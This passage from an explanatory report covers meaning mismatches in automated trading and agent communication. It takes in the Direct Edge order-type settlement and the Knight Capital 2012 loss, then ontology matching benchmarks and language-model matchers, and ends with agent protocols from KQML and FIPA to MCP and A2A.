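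Hide Not Slide began with a request in late 2008 from a high-frequency trading firm, which complained that price sliding made its orders lose their place to later ones. The firm told Direct Edge that a new order type would probably raise its traffic from 4–5 million orders a day to 12–15 million. Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide in May 2009 and explained it in an e-mail to all its subscribers. After consulting that firm and another high-frequency trader, it changed how the order type worked on EDGX but did not tell all its members. Its technical specifications still wrongly stated that EDGX ranked these orders at their full price.

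Direct Edge also changed what an unmarked order meant. The default was Price Adjust until July 2010, when the two platforms became registered exchanges and the default switched to Hide Not Slide. In October it went back to Price Adjust on both exchanges, and in November it returned to Hide Not Slide on EDGA only. If a broker sent EDGA the same unmarked order throughout 2010, the method used to rank it would have changed three times. Direct Edge updated its public specifications, but before the October change it also contacted certain high-frequency firms to remind them to mark their orders, because it feared losing revenue if they forgot.

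The code for marking an order could also have caused confusion. Direct Edge used the letter "h" in field 18, which holds execution instructions. In FIX 5.0, "h" in that field means that the exchange is not allowed to route the order elsewhere, according to OnixS's *FIX 5.0 : ExecInst &lt;18&gt; field*. A broker that used the standard code only to keep an order on the exchange could also have changed the order's rank. The SEC did not report any case of this.

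In 2010 some members complained that new orders on EDGX appeared to jump ahead of earlier ones at the same price. Direct Edge changed the software on 2 September but did not amend its rules to match.

The SEC found that the two exchanges had broken the law by failing to file accurate rules and by not following the rules they had filed. It also found that they had violated a 2011 order to stop such breaches. They agreed to a censure and a joint penalty of $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Courthouse News reported that the settlement was the SEC's largest with a national securities exchange up to then and the first to focus on order types.

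The SEC did not charge fraud or estimate how much money traders had lost. Still, the mismatch was not innocent on Direct Edge's side, because it had designed the order types and explained them accurately to some customers while others had to rely on incomplete documents. The settlement therefore required the exchanges to give all members the same information. Their chief executives also had to certify once a year for three years that the rules described every order type. The SEC had approved corrected rules before the settlement, more than four years after the exchanges opened.

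### Knight Capital and the reused flag

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS system split customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new SMARS code for it. To mark the orders, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no field) that had previously activated a function named Power Peg.

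Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone activated the function after that, it would send child orders indefinitely. The programmers planned to delete Power Peg when they installed the new code, which would have left the flag with only one meaning.

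Knight began the installation on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth responded to the flag by running Power Peg.

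In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned the 212 orders that activated Power Peg into millions of child orders and made more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight's first response spread the fault from one server to all eight. While SMARS was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to yes in its new sense, and Power Peg was now the only code on those servers that could respond to it.

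Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges (SEC (2013)). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

This mismatch was entirely within one firm. The exchanges interpreted every child order as Knight's router had written it. It still matters for agents of different firms because those firms rarely update their software at the same time. Knight owned all eight servers and could have compared them in minutes, but a buyer that gives "approved" a new meaning can't inspect its suppliers' systems to see which still use the old one. Reverting to the previous version is as dangerous as it was at Knight if the other side keeps sending messages in the new sense.

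It is safer to give each new meaning a new code. OnixS's list for field 18 keeps retired codes and labels them deprecated, so that nobody mistakes them for unused codes. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it or rejected the orders.

Retiring a field is also safer than redefining it. In 2018 the exchange IEX announced that it would no longer require field 21 and would ignore any value in it (IEX's *New FIX Tag for Routed Executions and Update to HandInst* (2018)). It phased in the change over two weeks, so some connections followed the new rule before others, but customers could keep sending their old messages throughout. However, a customer who missed the announcement would have received no error and might have thought the value still had an effect.

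### Testing a connection before using it

Before trading, a firm can certify its software by testing it against a venue's or partner's test system, which can reveal differences in meaning. The FIX implementation guide suggests spending 20% of the effort on the connection and basic message exchange, and the rest on the trading systems at each end. Some networks offer a cheaper "syntactical" certification, which checks only whether messages conform to FIX. Every order in both the Direct Edge and Knight cases would have passed this check. Functional certification tests what the systems do with the messages, so it can find a mismatch if the testers think of the right scenario.

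Testing Hide Not Slide would have required two buy orders, a locked price and a seller, so that testers could check which buyer traded first. They would also have had to repeat the test after each change of default (see the later section on testing shared terms). Test systems can cause trouble too. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

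The FIX Trading Community has since tried to make rules of engagement readable by computers. Its *FIX Orchestra* describes how firms were still exchanging documents and scheduling calls to interpret them twenty years after the first FIX connections. With the group's Orchestra standard, a firm can publish a file of its messages, fields and codes, and software can compare two firms' files. The file can also specify the expected reply to a message under a given condition, according to the group's *Orchestra Online*.

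This would make some mismatches much easier to find. A file that defined "h" as Hide Not Slide would differ visibly from the FIX 5.0 list. But firms can still leave important meanings in ordinary prose. In Klein's example, the rule that an order naming a destination exchange cannot execute anywhere else is written as a sentence in the message description. Orchestra has a language for writing such conditions as formal rules, but somebody has to use it and write the rule correctly. If Direct Edge had based an Orchestra file on its specifications, the file would have contained the same error about EDGX.

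### Limits, kill switches and cancelled trades

Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, brokers must use pre-trade risk checks to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Knight had several such checks, but it applied most of them before orders reached SMARS, where the fault was. Knight did cap the price of orders in SMARS, but not for orders like the 212, which arrived before the market opened.

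The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. At that morning's average pace, an automatic check on the limit would have triggered in about a second.

A check like this works even when the cause of the problem is unknown, but it protects a firm only if it uses that firm's definition of the limit. The check in the approved-vendor example used the supplier's definition, so the buyer needed a separate cap in its own payment system. Even a well-designed cap would not have helped the brokers at Direct Edge, because losing a place in the queue doesn't exceed any limit.

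The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. A customer's order for 1,000 shares should never lead to trades in more than 1,000. Such a check comes closer to detecting a mismatch in meaning, because it compares what the system did with what the customer asked for. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information.

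A kill switch stops a system that is already misbehaving. It prevents further losses but does not undo the trades already made. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group but no procedure for halting SMARS, so its technicians looked for the fault while the losses grew. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

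Exchanges can cancel some of those trades as "clearly erroneous", but they decide by the price, not by what either party meant. In 2012, when an event affected 20 or more stocks, a trade generally had to be at least 30% away from a reference price to qualify for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks after the Knight incident, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest. The strict threshold protects counterparties, who traded in good faith and may already have resold the shares. A platform that reverses trades can also be sued, as the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine was.

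Limits, kill switches and cancellation can all reduce the cost of a mismatch, but the parties will discover the mismatch only if somebody compares what each side believes it agreed to.

### A formal language for comparing trades

US securities firms already make such a comparison every day. After a trade, the buyer's and seller's brokers separately report it to a clearinghouse, an organization that matches the reports and guarantees the trades whose reports agree. In the early 1990s the matching took place overnight, and the shares and money changed hands five days after the trade, which left time to resolve disagreements.

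According to *Symbolic Representation of Securities Trade Settlement Messages*, a 1993 working paper by Ginsburg, Kimbrough and Weber, about 1% of stock trades and 20–30% of bond trades failed to match when the clearinghouse compared brokers' reports. Nearly 15,000 reports a day failed across eight US markets, and resolving them cost about $75 each, or some $250 million a year. The clearinghouse returned a code showing that a report had no match but not why, so brokers' staff had to telephone each other. Of the New York Stock Exchange trades that did match, only 53% matched exactly. The others had discrepancies such as different times or traders' badge numbers.

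Ginsburg and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed records with Kimbrough and Moore's formal language for business. Each report would become a logical statement of the trade's parties, security, time, number of shares and price. In one example, a broker buys 5,000 shares at $85.25 each. If the seller's report differed only in price, a rule would identify the mismatch and return both prices. The brokers' software could then apply its own policy, such as splitting a small difference. It would treat the trade as provisional until the two reports matched, and as an obligation after that.

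They built a prototype on a Macintosh with four brokerage firms and 18 trades, and planted errors in the reports. The prototype matched the reports and listed the discrepancies, but automatic messages between firms to resolve them were still under development.

The proposal covers settlement after a trade, so it would not have helped the first broker at Direct Edge, whose order went unfilled and produced no trade to report. The rules also compare values, such as two prices, so they would miss a case in which both firms wrote the same value but meant different things by it.

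Separate reports could still have exposed the approved-vendor mismatch before anything shipped. After the first message about parts, the buyer would have reported a request for a quotation and the supplier an order worth 48,000, and the firms could have sorted out the difference. But the reports would have had to use terms that a computer could compare, and firms with their own vocabularies first need a way to work out which of their terms correspond.

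## Ontology matching: computing which terms correspond

Software can compare two firms' terms only if each firm has written explicit definitions in a form a computer can process. An ontology is a set of such definitions, covering the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. For example, a purchasing ontology might state that every vendor is a company that has signed a contract, and that no vendor is a reseller. Ontology matching works out which terms in two ontologies correspond.

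Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *OAEI-LLM-T*, write a correspondence as four items, (*e*1, *e*2, *r*, *c*). *e*1 and *e*2 are terms, one from each ontology, *r* is the relation between them, and *c* is the matcher's confidence, from 0 to 1. The first term may be equal to the second, narrower than it, broader than it, or disjoint from it (nothing can fall under both). A set of correspondences is called an alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. A matching program normally drops any correspondence whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

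### Aligning "vendor", "supplier" and "reseller"

Suppose the two firms in the approved-vendor example each publish a small ontology.

| Firm | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Vendor | A company that has signed a supply contract with the buyer |
| Buyer | Reseller | A company that ships a vendor's goods but has signed nothing with the buyer |
| Supplier | Supplier | Any company that may ship goods under the contract |
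| Supplier | Reseller | A supplier that ships on behalf of the company that signed |

In the correct alignment, Vendor is narrower than Supplier because Vendor covers only the company that signed, while Supplier also covers its resellers, which may ship goods too. The two firms' terms for a reseller are equivalent, and Vendor is disjoint from both.

Suppose a matcher reports that Vendor equals Supplier, with a confidence of 0.93, because the words are near-synonyms in ordinary English. The buyer's payment system may then accept any supplier as a vendor. The other firm's ontology counts resellers as suppliers, so the system would pay an invoice from a company that the buyer never screened. If the matcher had reported that Vendor is narrower than Supplier, the system would still have had to check whether the company on the invoice had signed.

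Knowing only that "vendor" is narrower than "supplier" is enough for some purposes. If the buyer's agent reports that a company is a vendor, the supplier's system can safely record it as a supplier. Van Diggelen (2007), who developed a system for agents with different ontologies, distinguishes sound communication from lossless communication. Recording the vendor as a supplier is sound because the supplier's system infers nothing false, but it loses the information that the company signed a contract. Translating permissions this way is more dangerous. If the buyer allows vendors to send invoices and the supplier's system replaces "vendor" with "supplier", the permission then covers every reseller.

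### How matchers find correspondences

Ontology matchers use the names of terms, their place in the hierarchy, the individual items filed under them and the logical rules that connect them, according to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026).

The simplest method pairs terms that have the same name. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which has organized comparisons of matchers since 2004, uses this method as a baseline. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99.7% of same-name pairs were correct for ontologies of human and mouse anatomy, but only 76% were correct for seven ontologies about organizing conferences. Anatomists largely share a vocabulary, while conference organizers, like companies, use common words in their own ways. Same-name matching also missed 38% of the correct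 pairs for anatomy and 59% for conferences. Matchers can find more by allowing for spelling differences or looking up synonyms, but a synonym dictionary would also encourage the false match between "vendor" and "supplier".

A structural method compares each term's neighbors. If the buyer's Vendor has a contract number and a screening date, while the other firm's Supplier has a warehouse and a shipping capacity, the matcher can lower its confidence that the two terms are equivalent. In practice, matchers may rely on names more than their designs suggest. The OAEI organizers ran LogMap, a long-established matcher, on records of drug reactions that had no names, and it paired none of them. When the organizers added names, LogMap found pairs, but changing a record's neighbors did not change the output.

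Shared instances are often better evidence than wording of how a firm uses a term. Suppose both firms hold records on the same 40 companies. The buyer lists 25 of them as vendors, and the supplier lists those 25 and 10 others as suppliers. That pattern suggests that "vendor" is narrower than "supplier", however similar the words are. But the firms would have to show each other their lists of business partners, and many would refuse.

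Logical repair looks for contradictions in a finished alignment. In the example, the buyer's ontology implies that no vendor is a reseller, and in the supplier's, every reseller is a supplier. If Vendor equals Supplier, every reseller is also a vendor, which the buyer's ontology rules out, so no reseller can exist. A reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of definitions, can detect this, and a repair program can then delete or weaken the correspondence that caused it. The reasoner would find no contradiction if the buyer had not written down that vendors and resellers are disjoint.

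*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) gives a real example from two defence ontologies that both have the term "event". In one of them, HQDM, an event is instantaneous and anything that lasts is an activity. LogMap and a lighter version of it both matched the two "event" terms as equal and missed the better match with HQDM's "activity". Read as logic, LogMap's output implied that every activity in HQDM is an event, so the alignment changed the meaning of HQDM when it was only supposed to connect it to the other ontology. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) guards against such overstatement by using a reasoner to check, for 13 pairs of ontologies, whether each proposed correspondence holds at its claimed strength, and downgrades those that do not.

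### Measuring accuracy, and the 2025 results

To test a matcher, researchers compare its alignment *A* with a reference alignment *R* that experts prepared or checked. Precision is the share of reported correspondences that are correct, |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|. Recall is the share of correct correspondences that the matcher found, |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the anatomy test, the matcher Matcha reported 1,485 correspondences with a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 93.1%. It therefore got about 1,412 right and 73 wrong, and missed about 104.

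The 2025 evaluation had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems. The table below shows the system with the highest F1 on each of seven tracks. It also gives the scores of Agent-OM, a matcher built on commercial language models, on those it entered.

| Track | Best system | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agent-OM's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge graphs from fan wikis | DogMa | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | – |
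| Conferences | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Circular economy | LogMap | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Digital humanities | Matcha | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Conferences in different languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 | – |
| Industrial product classifications | MDMapper | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | – |

On five pairs of biomedical ontologies, the best F1 scores without training data ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. The organizers see the quality of the top systems plateauing on the standard schema-matching tracks.

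A matcher's confidence can be misleading. In the circular-economy track, Matcha's highest-confidence correspondences were all wrong. Dropping correspondences with a confidence below 0.9 still raised precision from 15% to 46% without losing any correct matches. All four systems paired terms merely because their names shared a word.

The product classification track is the closest to trade. Companies sort what they buy and sell using schemes such as UNSPSC, GPC, ETIM and eClass, which divide the same goods differently. Matchers had to determine whether two categories were equal, one contained the other, or they overlapped. Of the 19,620 correspondences between GPC and UNSPSC in the reference alignment, only 255 are between equal categories, and more than 17,000 are overlaps. No system had an F1 score above 0.6% on that pair.

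The programs' design partly explains that result. According to OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation*, most of the systems had little support for relations other than "equal", and a matcher that reports only "equal" could find at most 1.3% of the GPC–UNSPSC correspondences. On ETIM and eClass, where nearly two-thirds of the correspondences are equal, MDMapper reached 97% precision but only 29% recall. Giving credit for partly correct relations raised the best average across the industrial datasets only from 9% to 13%. Agent-OM did not enter this track, so the results don't show how well language models would do. The 2026 campaign, with results due on 30 September, kept the track and added one on defence and intelligence ontologies (OAEI (2026)).

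### Language-model matchers and their typical errors

A language-model matcher usually starts with a low-compute search for target terms that resemble the source term. It then gives the model the candidates, with their synonyms or definitions, and asks which, if any, has the same meaning as the source term.

Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) use LogMap to find the correspondences and a language model only to decide the uncertain ones. In the 2025 anatomy test, LogMap alone made about 116 wrong matches. Adding the language model reduced that to about 48 and lost only about 10 correct matches.

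Models match terms much less accurately when no exact counterpart exists. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentMap* by starting with pairs of equal terms and deleting some of the matching terms from the target ontology. For those pairs, the correct answer was then the next broader term, with the relation "narrower". On a set of drug terms, a model that had to choose the target and the relation in one step got 98% of the equal terms right but fewer than 3% of the narrower ones.

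Song and colleagues' own system, AgentMap, first looks for an equal term and compares any candidate with that candidate's closest broader and narrower neighbors. If it finds no equal term, it climbs the target hierarchy level by level to look for a broader one. This approach raised accuracy on the narrower drug terms to 38%, and accuracy across four datasets ranged from 17% to 51%. Some of the errors were presumably false reports of "equal" and others the wrong broader term, but Song and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. They mainly used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

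Other studies did find false equality to be a common error. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025), five fine-tuned models labeled pairs of research topics as broader, narrower, the same or none of these, and the most common mistake was to label a broader or narrower topic as the same. *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (2026) found errors in both directions, and smaller models made more of them.

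Many of the mistakes language models make in ontology matching look reasonable. *GenOM* (2025) describes a model that judged biperiden, a drug for symptoms of Parkinson's disease, equal to biperiden hydrochloride. Their descriptions were almost the same, but the target ontology treats the two as separate substances. Qiang and colleagues sorted the errors that ten language models from 2024 made on matching tasks. When the models erred on anatomy, they often chose a subclass of the right term or a pair that someone could defend, and few of the incorrect pairs were plainly unrelated. A person who skims such an alignment will probably approve it. Some apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the reference alignment, because Qiang and colleagues found that the experts' answers can also be faulty.

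High scores on public tests may not carry over to a company's private vocabulary either. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues, which found that a prompting method that had worked on OAEI tests lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. They attributed the drop to the number of candidates and to the broader and narrower relations between terms. Models may also have seen the public answers in training, an advantage they would not have with a firm's internal definitions.

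### Why a high average may not be enough for trade

A deal usually depends on several terms. If a matcher has a precision of 90% and its errors are independent, the chance that ten correspondences are all correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance would be about 60% at Matcha's 95% precision on anatomy, and less than 1% at ALIN's 62% on conferences. A matcher would need a precision of about 99% to have a 90% chance of getting all ten right.

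Errors are probably not independent. A matcher with a wrong model of how the buyer organizes credit may mismatch "limit", "balance" and "exposure" together. In the extreme case, all ten errors fall in the same deals, so 90% of deals have no error and the rest are entirely wrong. If every deal instead has exactly one error, precision is still 90%, but no deal is entirely right. A firm therefore can't tell from average precision alone how many of its deals are safe.

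Average scores also include many terms that are easy to match. LogMapLt, the fastest system in the anatomy test, found 73% of all the correct correspondences but only 29% of those between terms with different names. A word like "limit" poses a further problem because both firms use it, so a name-based matcher assigns high confidence to the match even if the meanings differ.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but the two kinds of error have different consequences in trade. If the matcher misses a correspondence, the agent finds no counterpart for a term and can ask a person. If the matcher wrongly marks two terms as equal, the agent has no reason to ask, and the deal goes ahead. A firm choosing a matcher should therefore give precision more weight than F1 does. On the conference track, ALIN had the best F1 score, but LogMap and Matcha were well ahead of it on a version of the score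 that favors precision.

A buyer's staff could check ten correspondences by hand in a few minutes, which would be sensible for a large contract but harder to justify for thousands of small purchases from sellers the firm will use once.

### Working out the terms during the conversation

Matching in advance requires each firm to disclose its ontology, although a deal may need only a small part of it. Researchers have therefore designed ways for agents to agree on each term's meaning when it comes up. The semantic layers now proposed for agent protocols would also need this step.

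*Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* (Bailin and Truszkowski, 2002) describes a protocol for software agents that search scientific archives. An agent that receives an unfamiliar term first tries to interpret it using its own ontology and general word knowledge. It can then send its interpretation back for confirmation or ask for clarification, and the other agent answers with a synonym, a broader or narrower term, or a definition. The exchange continues until the receiver understands the term, which it may then add to its own ontology. In the approved-vendor example, the supplier's agent could ask whether "vendor" means "supplier", and the buyer's agent could reply that it means only a supplier that has signed.

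Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol with two archives, NASA's Global Change Master Directory and NOAA's Wind and Sea Index. The demonstration showed that the exchange could work, but they had chosen the archives themselves and wrote that the protocol still needed testing with many archives that nobody had preselected.

The OAEI's interactive track measures how much matchers improve when they can ask a user about doubtful correspondences. A program with access to the right answers simulates the user. On the conference ontologies, ALIN's precision rose from 65% to 90% after 187 requests, which covered 554 possible correspondences. When the simulated user gave wrong answers 30% of the time, ALIN's precision fell to 54%, below the 65% it reached without questions. LogMap asked fewer than half as many questions, and its precision fell only from 82% without questions to 80% at the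 same error rate.

Agents can also wait to exchange parts of their ontologies until communication becomes ineffective. Van Diggelen's system, ANEMONE, starts an exchange only when it detects such a problem, which keeps the shared vocabulary as small as possible. But a silent failure like the approved-vendor mismatch would not trigger an exchange, because the system would not detect it.

Two agents may also disagree about a proposed correspondence. *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS*, by Laera, Blacoe and colleagues, describes a way for them to argue about it. Each proposed correspondence comes with reasons for and against it, such as similar names or different neighbors in the hierarchy. Each agent ranks these kinds of reasons and sets its own confidence threshold. For each agent, an objection defeats an argument unless the agent ranks the argument's kind of reason above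 the objection's. The agents adopt the correspondences that survive under both rankings. A buyer's agent that ranked evidence from the hierarchy above evidence from names could reject "Vendor equals Supplier" even if the supplier's agent accepted it.

Arguing in full can reveal more than a firm wants a counterparty to know. Terry Payne and Valentina Tamma, who had worked on the argumentation method, later designed a dialogue for agents that each know some correspondences from earlier encounters. The agents take turns proposing a correspondence, compare how strongly each believes it, and object if they know a better match for either term. Neither agent has to disclose its full list of correspondences or its ontology.

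Jérôme Euzenat had agents start with a random alignment, or set of correspondences between their ontologies, and repair it after failures. Several agents classify the same objects using different ontologies. One agent uses the alignment to classify an object in another's terms. If the result conflicts with the other agent's own classification, they delete the responsible correspondence or weaken it, for example from "equal" to "narrower". In experiments published in 2014, the agents came to communicate successfully, and their alignments were about as accurate as those from logical repair programs. In 2017, Euzenat also let agents replace a discarded correspondence with a new one. They eventually stopped making mistakes, and all the correspondences they kept were correct, though they did not find every correct one.

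Paula Chocron and Marco Schorlemmer removed the need for objects that both agents can inspect. Their agents know the rules of a task, such as which message may follow which, but use different words. If one interpretation of a word would break the rules, the agent lowers its confidence in that interpretation and tries others. In simulations, agents learned to complete the task over repeated interactions.

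This could expose the mismatch over "approved", since the supplier's agent would confirm a shipment when the buyer's agent expected a quotation. It would not expose the mismatch over "limit" before a second order arrives, because a single order for 48,000 is allowed on either reading. Repair also relies on failures doing little harm. Euzenat's agents could misclassify as many objects as they needed to, while a supplier that learns from a failed exchange may already have shipped the parts.

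### Wrong definitions and convenient alignments

All these methods except comparing instances work with what a firm has written down, which may not match what its systems do. The supplier's ontology might define a limit as a total for the year, while its order system still checks each order against 50,000. Even a perfect matcher would then report that the two firms' limits are equal.

Firms can reduce this problem by comparing behavior. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares formal versions of legal provisions by the decisions they encode. Two firms could similarly run the same test cases through their systems (see the later section on testing shared terms). Past records can also help, but only for situations that have already occurred. If the supplier has never received two orders under one limit, its records fit both readings.

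A counterparty may also benefit from an inaccurate alignment. In *Arguing over ontology alignments*, Laera, Tamma and colleagues (2006) recognized that agents' interests would affect which correspondences they accept. In their later scheme, each agent chooses how to rank the reasons for accepting a correspondence, so a supplier's agent could rank similarity of names first only because that favors "Vendor equals Supplier" and lets its resellers send invoices. The simulated user in the OAEI's interactive track gave wrong answers at random, but a self-interested counterparty could answer honestly about most terms and mislead only on the few that affect the price.

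A buyer can protect itself by reading every permission it grants as narrowly as the definitions allow, and by requiring stronger evidence to match two terms as "equal" than as "narrower". Its payment system would then accept invoices only from the company that signed until a person agreed to include resellers. The buyer would reject some legitimate invoices and delay some deliveries as a result. But a supplier whose invoice is rejected has a reason to ask what "vendor" means, and the two firms can settle the question while only one invoice is in dispute.

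## Agent message standards from FIPA to A2A

Agents that have worked out which of their terms correspond still need a common way to ask, answer and promise. Researchers began designing general languages for this in the early 1990s. The best known was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which came from a US military-funded project on sharing knowledge between programs.

A KQML message opens with a performative, a word for what the sender is doing. The sender may tell the receiver something (`tell`), ask whether something is true (`ask-if`), or ask the receiver to achieve a goal (`achieve`). Other fields hold the content, its language, and the name of the ontology that defines its terms. Kimbrough and Moore's language for business messages also separates an act from its content.

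KQML's designers at first explained the performatives only in ordinary English, and research groups adapted them to their own projects. The computer scientist Munindar Singh observed in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that agents from different vendors, and even different research projects, could not communicate with each other.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities formed in 1996, tried to fix this with a standard set of 22 performatives, each defined in formal logic. An agent sends `cfp` (call for proposals) to invite bids or `request` to ask the receiver to do something, and the receiver answers a request with `agree` or `refuse`. In the approved-vendor example, the buyer's agent could have marked its messages `cfp` to make clear that it wanted quotations. A receiver that can't interpret a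 message can reply with `not-understood`, but the supplier's system would have had no reason to send that about the limit.

### Defining "inform" by what the sender believes

Suppose a supplier's agent, *i*, informs a buyer's agent, *j*, of a fact φ, that a certain valve is in stock. FIPA's definition of `inform` has a precondition and an intended effect:

- Precondition: `B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)`
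- Intended effect: `B_j φ`

`B_i φ` means that the supplier's agent believes the valve is in stock. `Bif_j φ` means that the buyer's agent already has a definite belief about whether it is, and `Uif_j φ` means that the buyer's agent leans one way without being certain. So the supplier's agent may send the message only if it believes the valve is in stock and doesn't believe that the buyer's agent already has a view. The message is intended to make the buyer's agent believe the valve is in stock, but the buyer's agent isn't required to believe it. Similarly, the sender of a `request` must not believe that the receiver already intends to perform the action, and the intended effect is that the receiver performs it.

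Now suppose the buyer orders the valve and learns it will take six weeks to arrive. The supplier's agent may have lied, or its stock database may have been out of date. Or the supplier may count a valve as "in stock" when the manufacturer has one, while the buyer meant the supplier's own shelves. The buyer's log contains the same message in all three cases. Only a lie would break FIPA's rule, and the buyer can't tell whether the agent lied because the evidence is inside the supplier's program.

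If the firms simply defined "in stock" differently, the supplier's agent complied with FIPA's rule, because it believed the statement was true by its own firm's definition. FIPA's logic covers what an agent must believe about a statement, but FIPA left the meaning of the statement's terms to the message's ontology field.

### Wooldridge's objection and Singh's commitments

Michael Wooldridge generalized this argument in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). Strangers can rely on a standard only if somebody can determine whether an agent complies with it. If compliance depends on beliefs, the checker has to work out from the agent's program what the agent believes when it sends a message. Nobody had a method for doing that with an arbitrary program. Even when a program's states have an exact logical interpretation, the check amounts to proving that one formula follows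 from another, which can take impractically long. In richer logics, no algorithm can do it in every case.

A team that writes both agents can still use FIPA's definitions as a design guide, because it can inspect both programs. But firms that trade with each other have conflicting interests, so a supplier has little reason to show a buyer its source code.

Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. In the notation that Singh and colleagues later used, a commitment has four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result that the debtor owes once the condition is met. Suppose a supplier's agent offers 400 valves for 48,000, with delivery within 30 days of payment. The offer creates this commitment:

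`C(supplier, buyer, buyer pays 48,000, supplier delivers 400 valves within 30 days)`

At this stage the supplier owes nothing. If the buyer pays on 1 June, the commitment becomes unconditional. The supplier discharges it by delivering on 20 June, or violates it by failing to deliver by 1 July, whatever its agent believed or intended. An auditor can check whether the supplier met the commitment from the messages, the bank record and the delivery note alone.

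The two firms still have to describe the events the same way. As with the order for bracelets, they may disagree about whether the courier's collection counts as delivery, and then one could record the commitment as discharged and the other as violated. Commitments at least show what the firms disagree about, which FIPA's definition does not.

Messages that cross in transit can also leave firms with different records, even if they agree on what every word means. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (2009), Amit Chopra and Singh considered a seller that withdraws an offer while the buyer's payment is on its way. The buyer concludes that the seller must deliver, but the seller concludes that the offer no longer exists.

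Neither FIPA's language nor commitments became the normal way for firms' software to communicate. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for FIPA's failure. Formal ontologies were costly to build and slow to use, and the ontology field in each message only named an ontology. The message standard gave agents that didn't already share an ontology no procedure for reconciling their terms. FIPA drafted a separate service for translating between ontologies, but it remained experimental. According to Yuan and colleagues, FIPA's language was also awkward to combine with web-era interfaces, and work on agent communication standards stagnated between 2010 and 2020.

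### The Model Context Protocol and A2A

Language models revived the field because they can interpret a request in ordinary English, so a protocol no longer has to define every communicative act. The new protocols specify far less about meaning than FIPA did.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a description and an input schema, and the agent chooses one to call. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a tool named `book_flight`. The schema can ensure that the agent supplies a valid date, but not that the agent and the tool's owner agree on what a booking is. One airline's tool might hold a seat for a day, and another's might charge the card immediately. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic,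 Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)).

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that delegate work to one another. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and on 17 August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organizations support it, including direct competitors, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Not all of them necessarily use it, but some firms run it in production. Huawei, for instance, uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with the agents in other companies' apps.

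A2A's designers assumed that neither agent can look inside the other. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a client sees nothing of the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. The designers thus accepted the limit Wooldridge had described, and A2A has no rules about beliefs.

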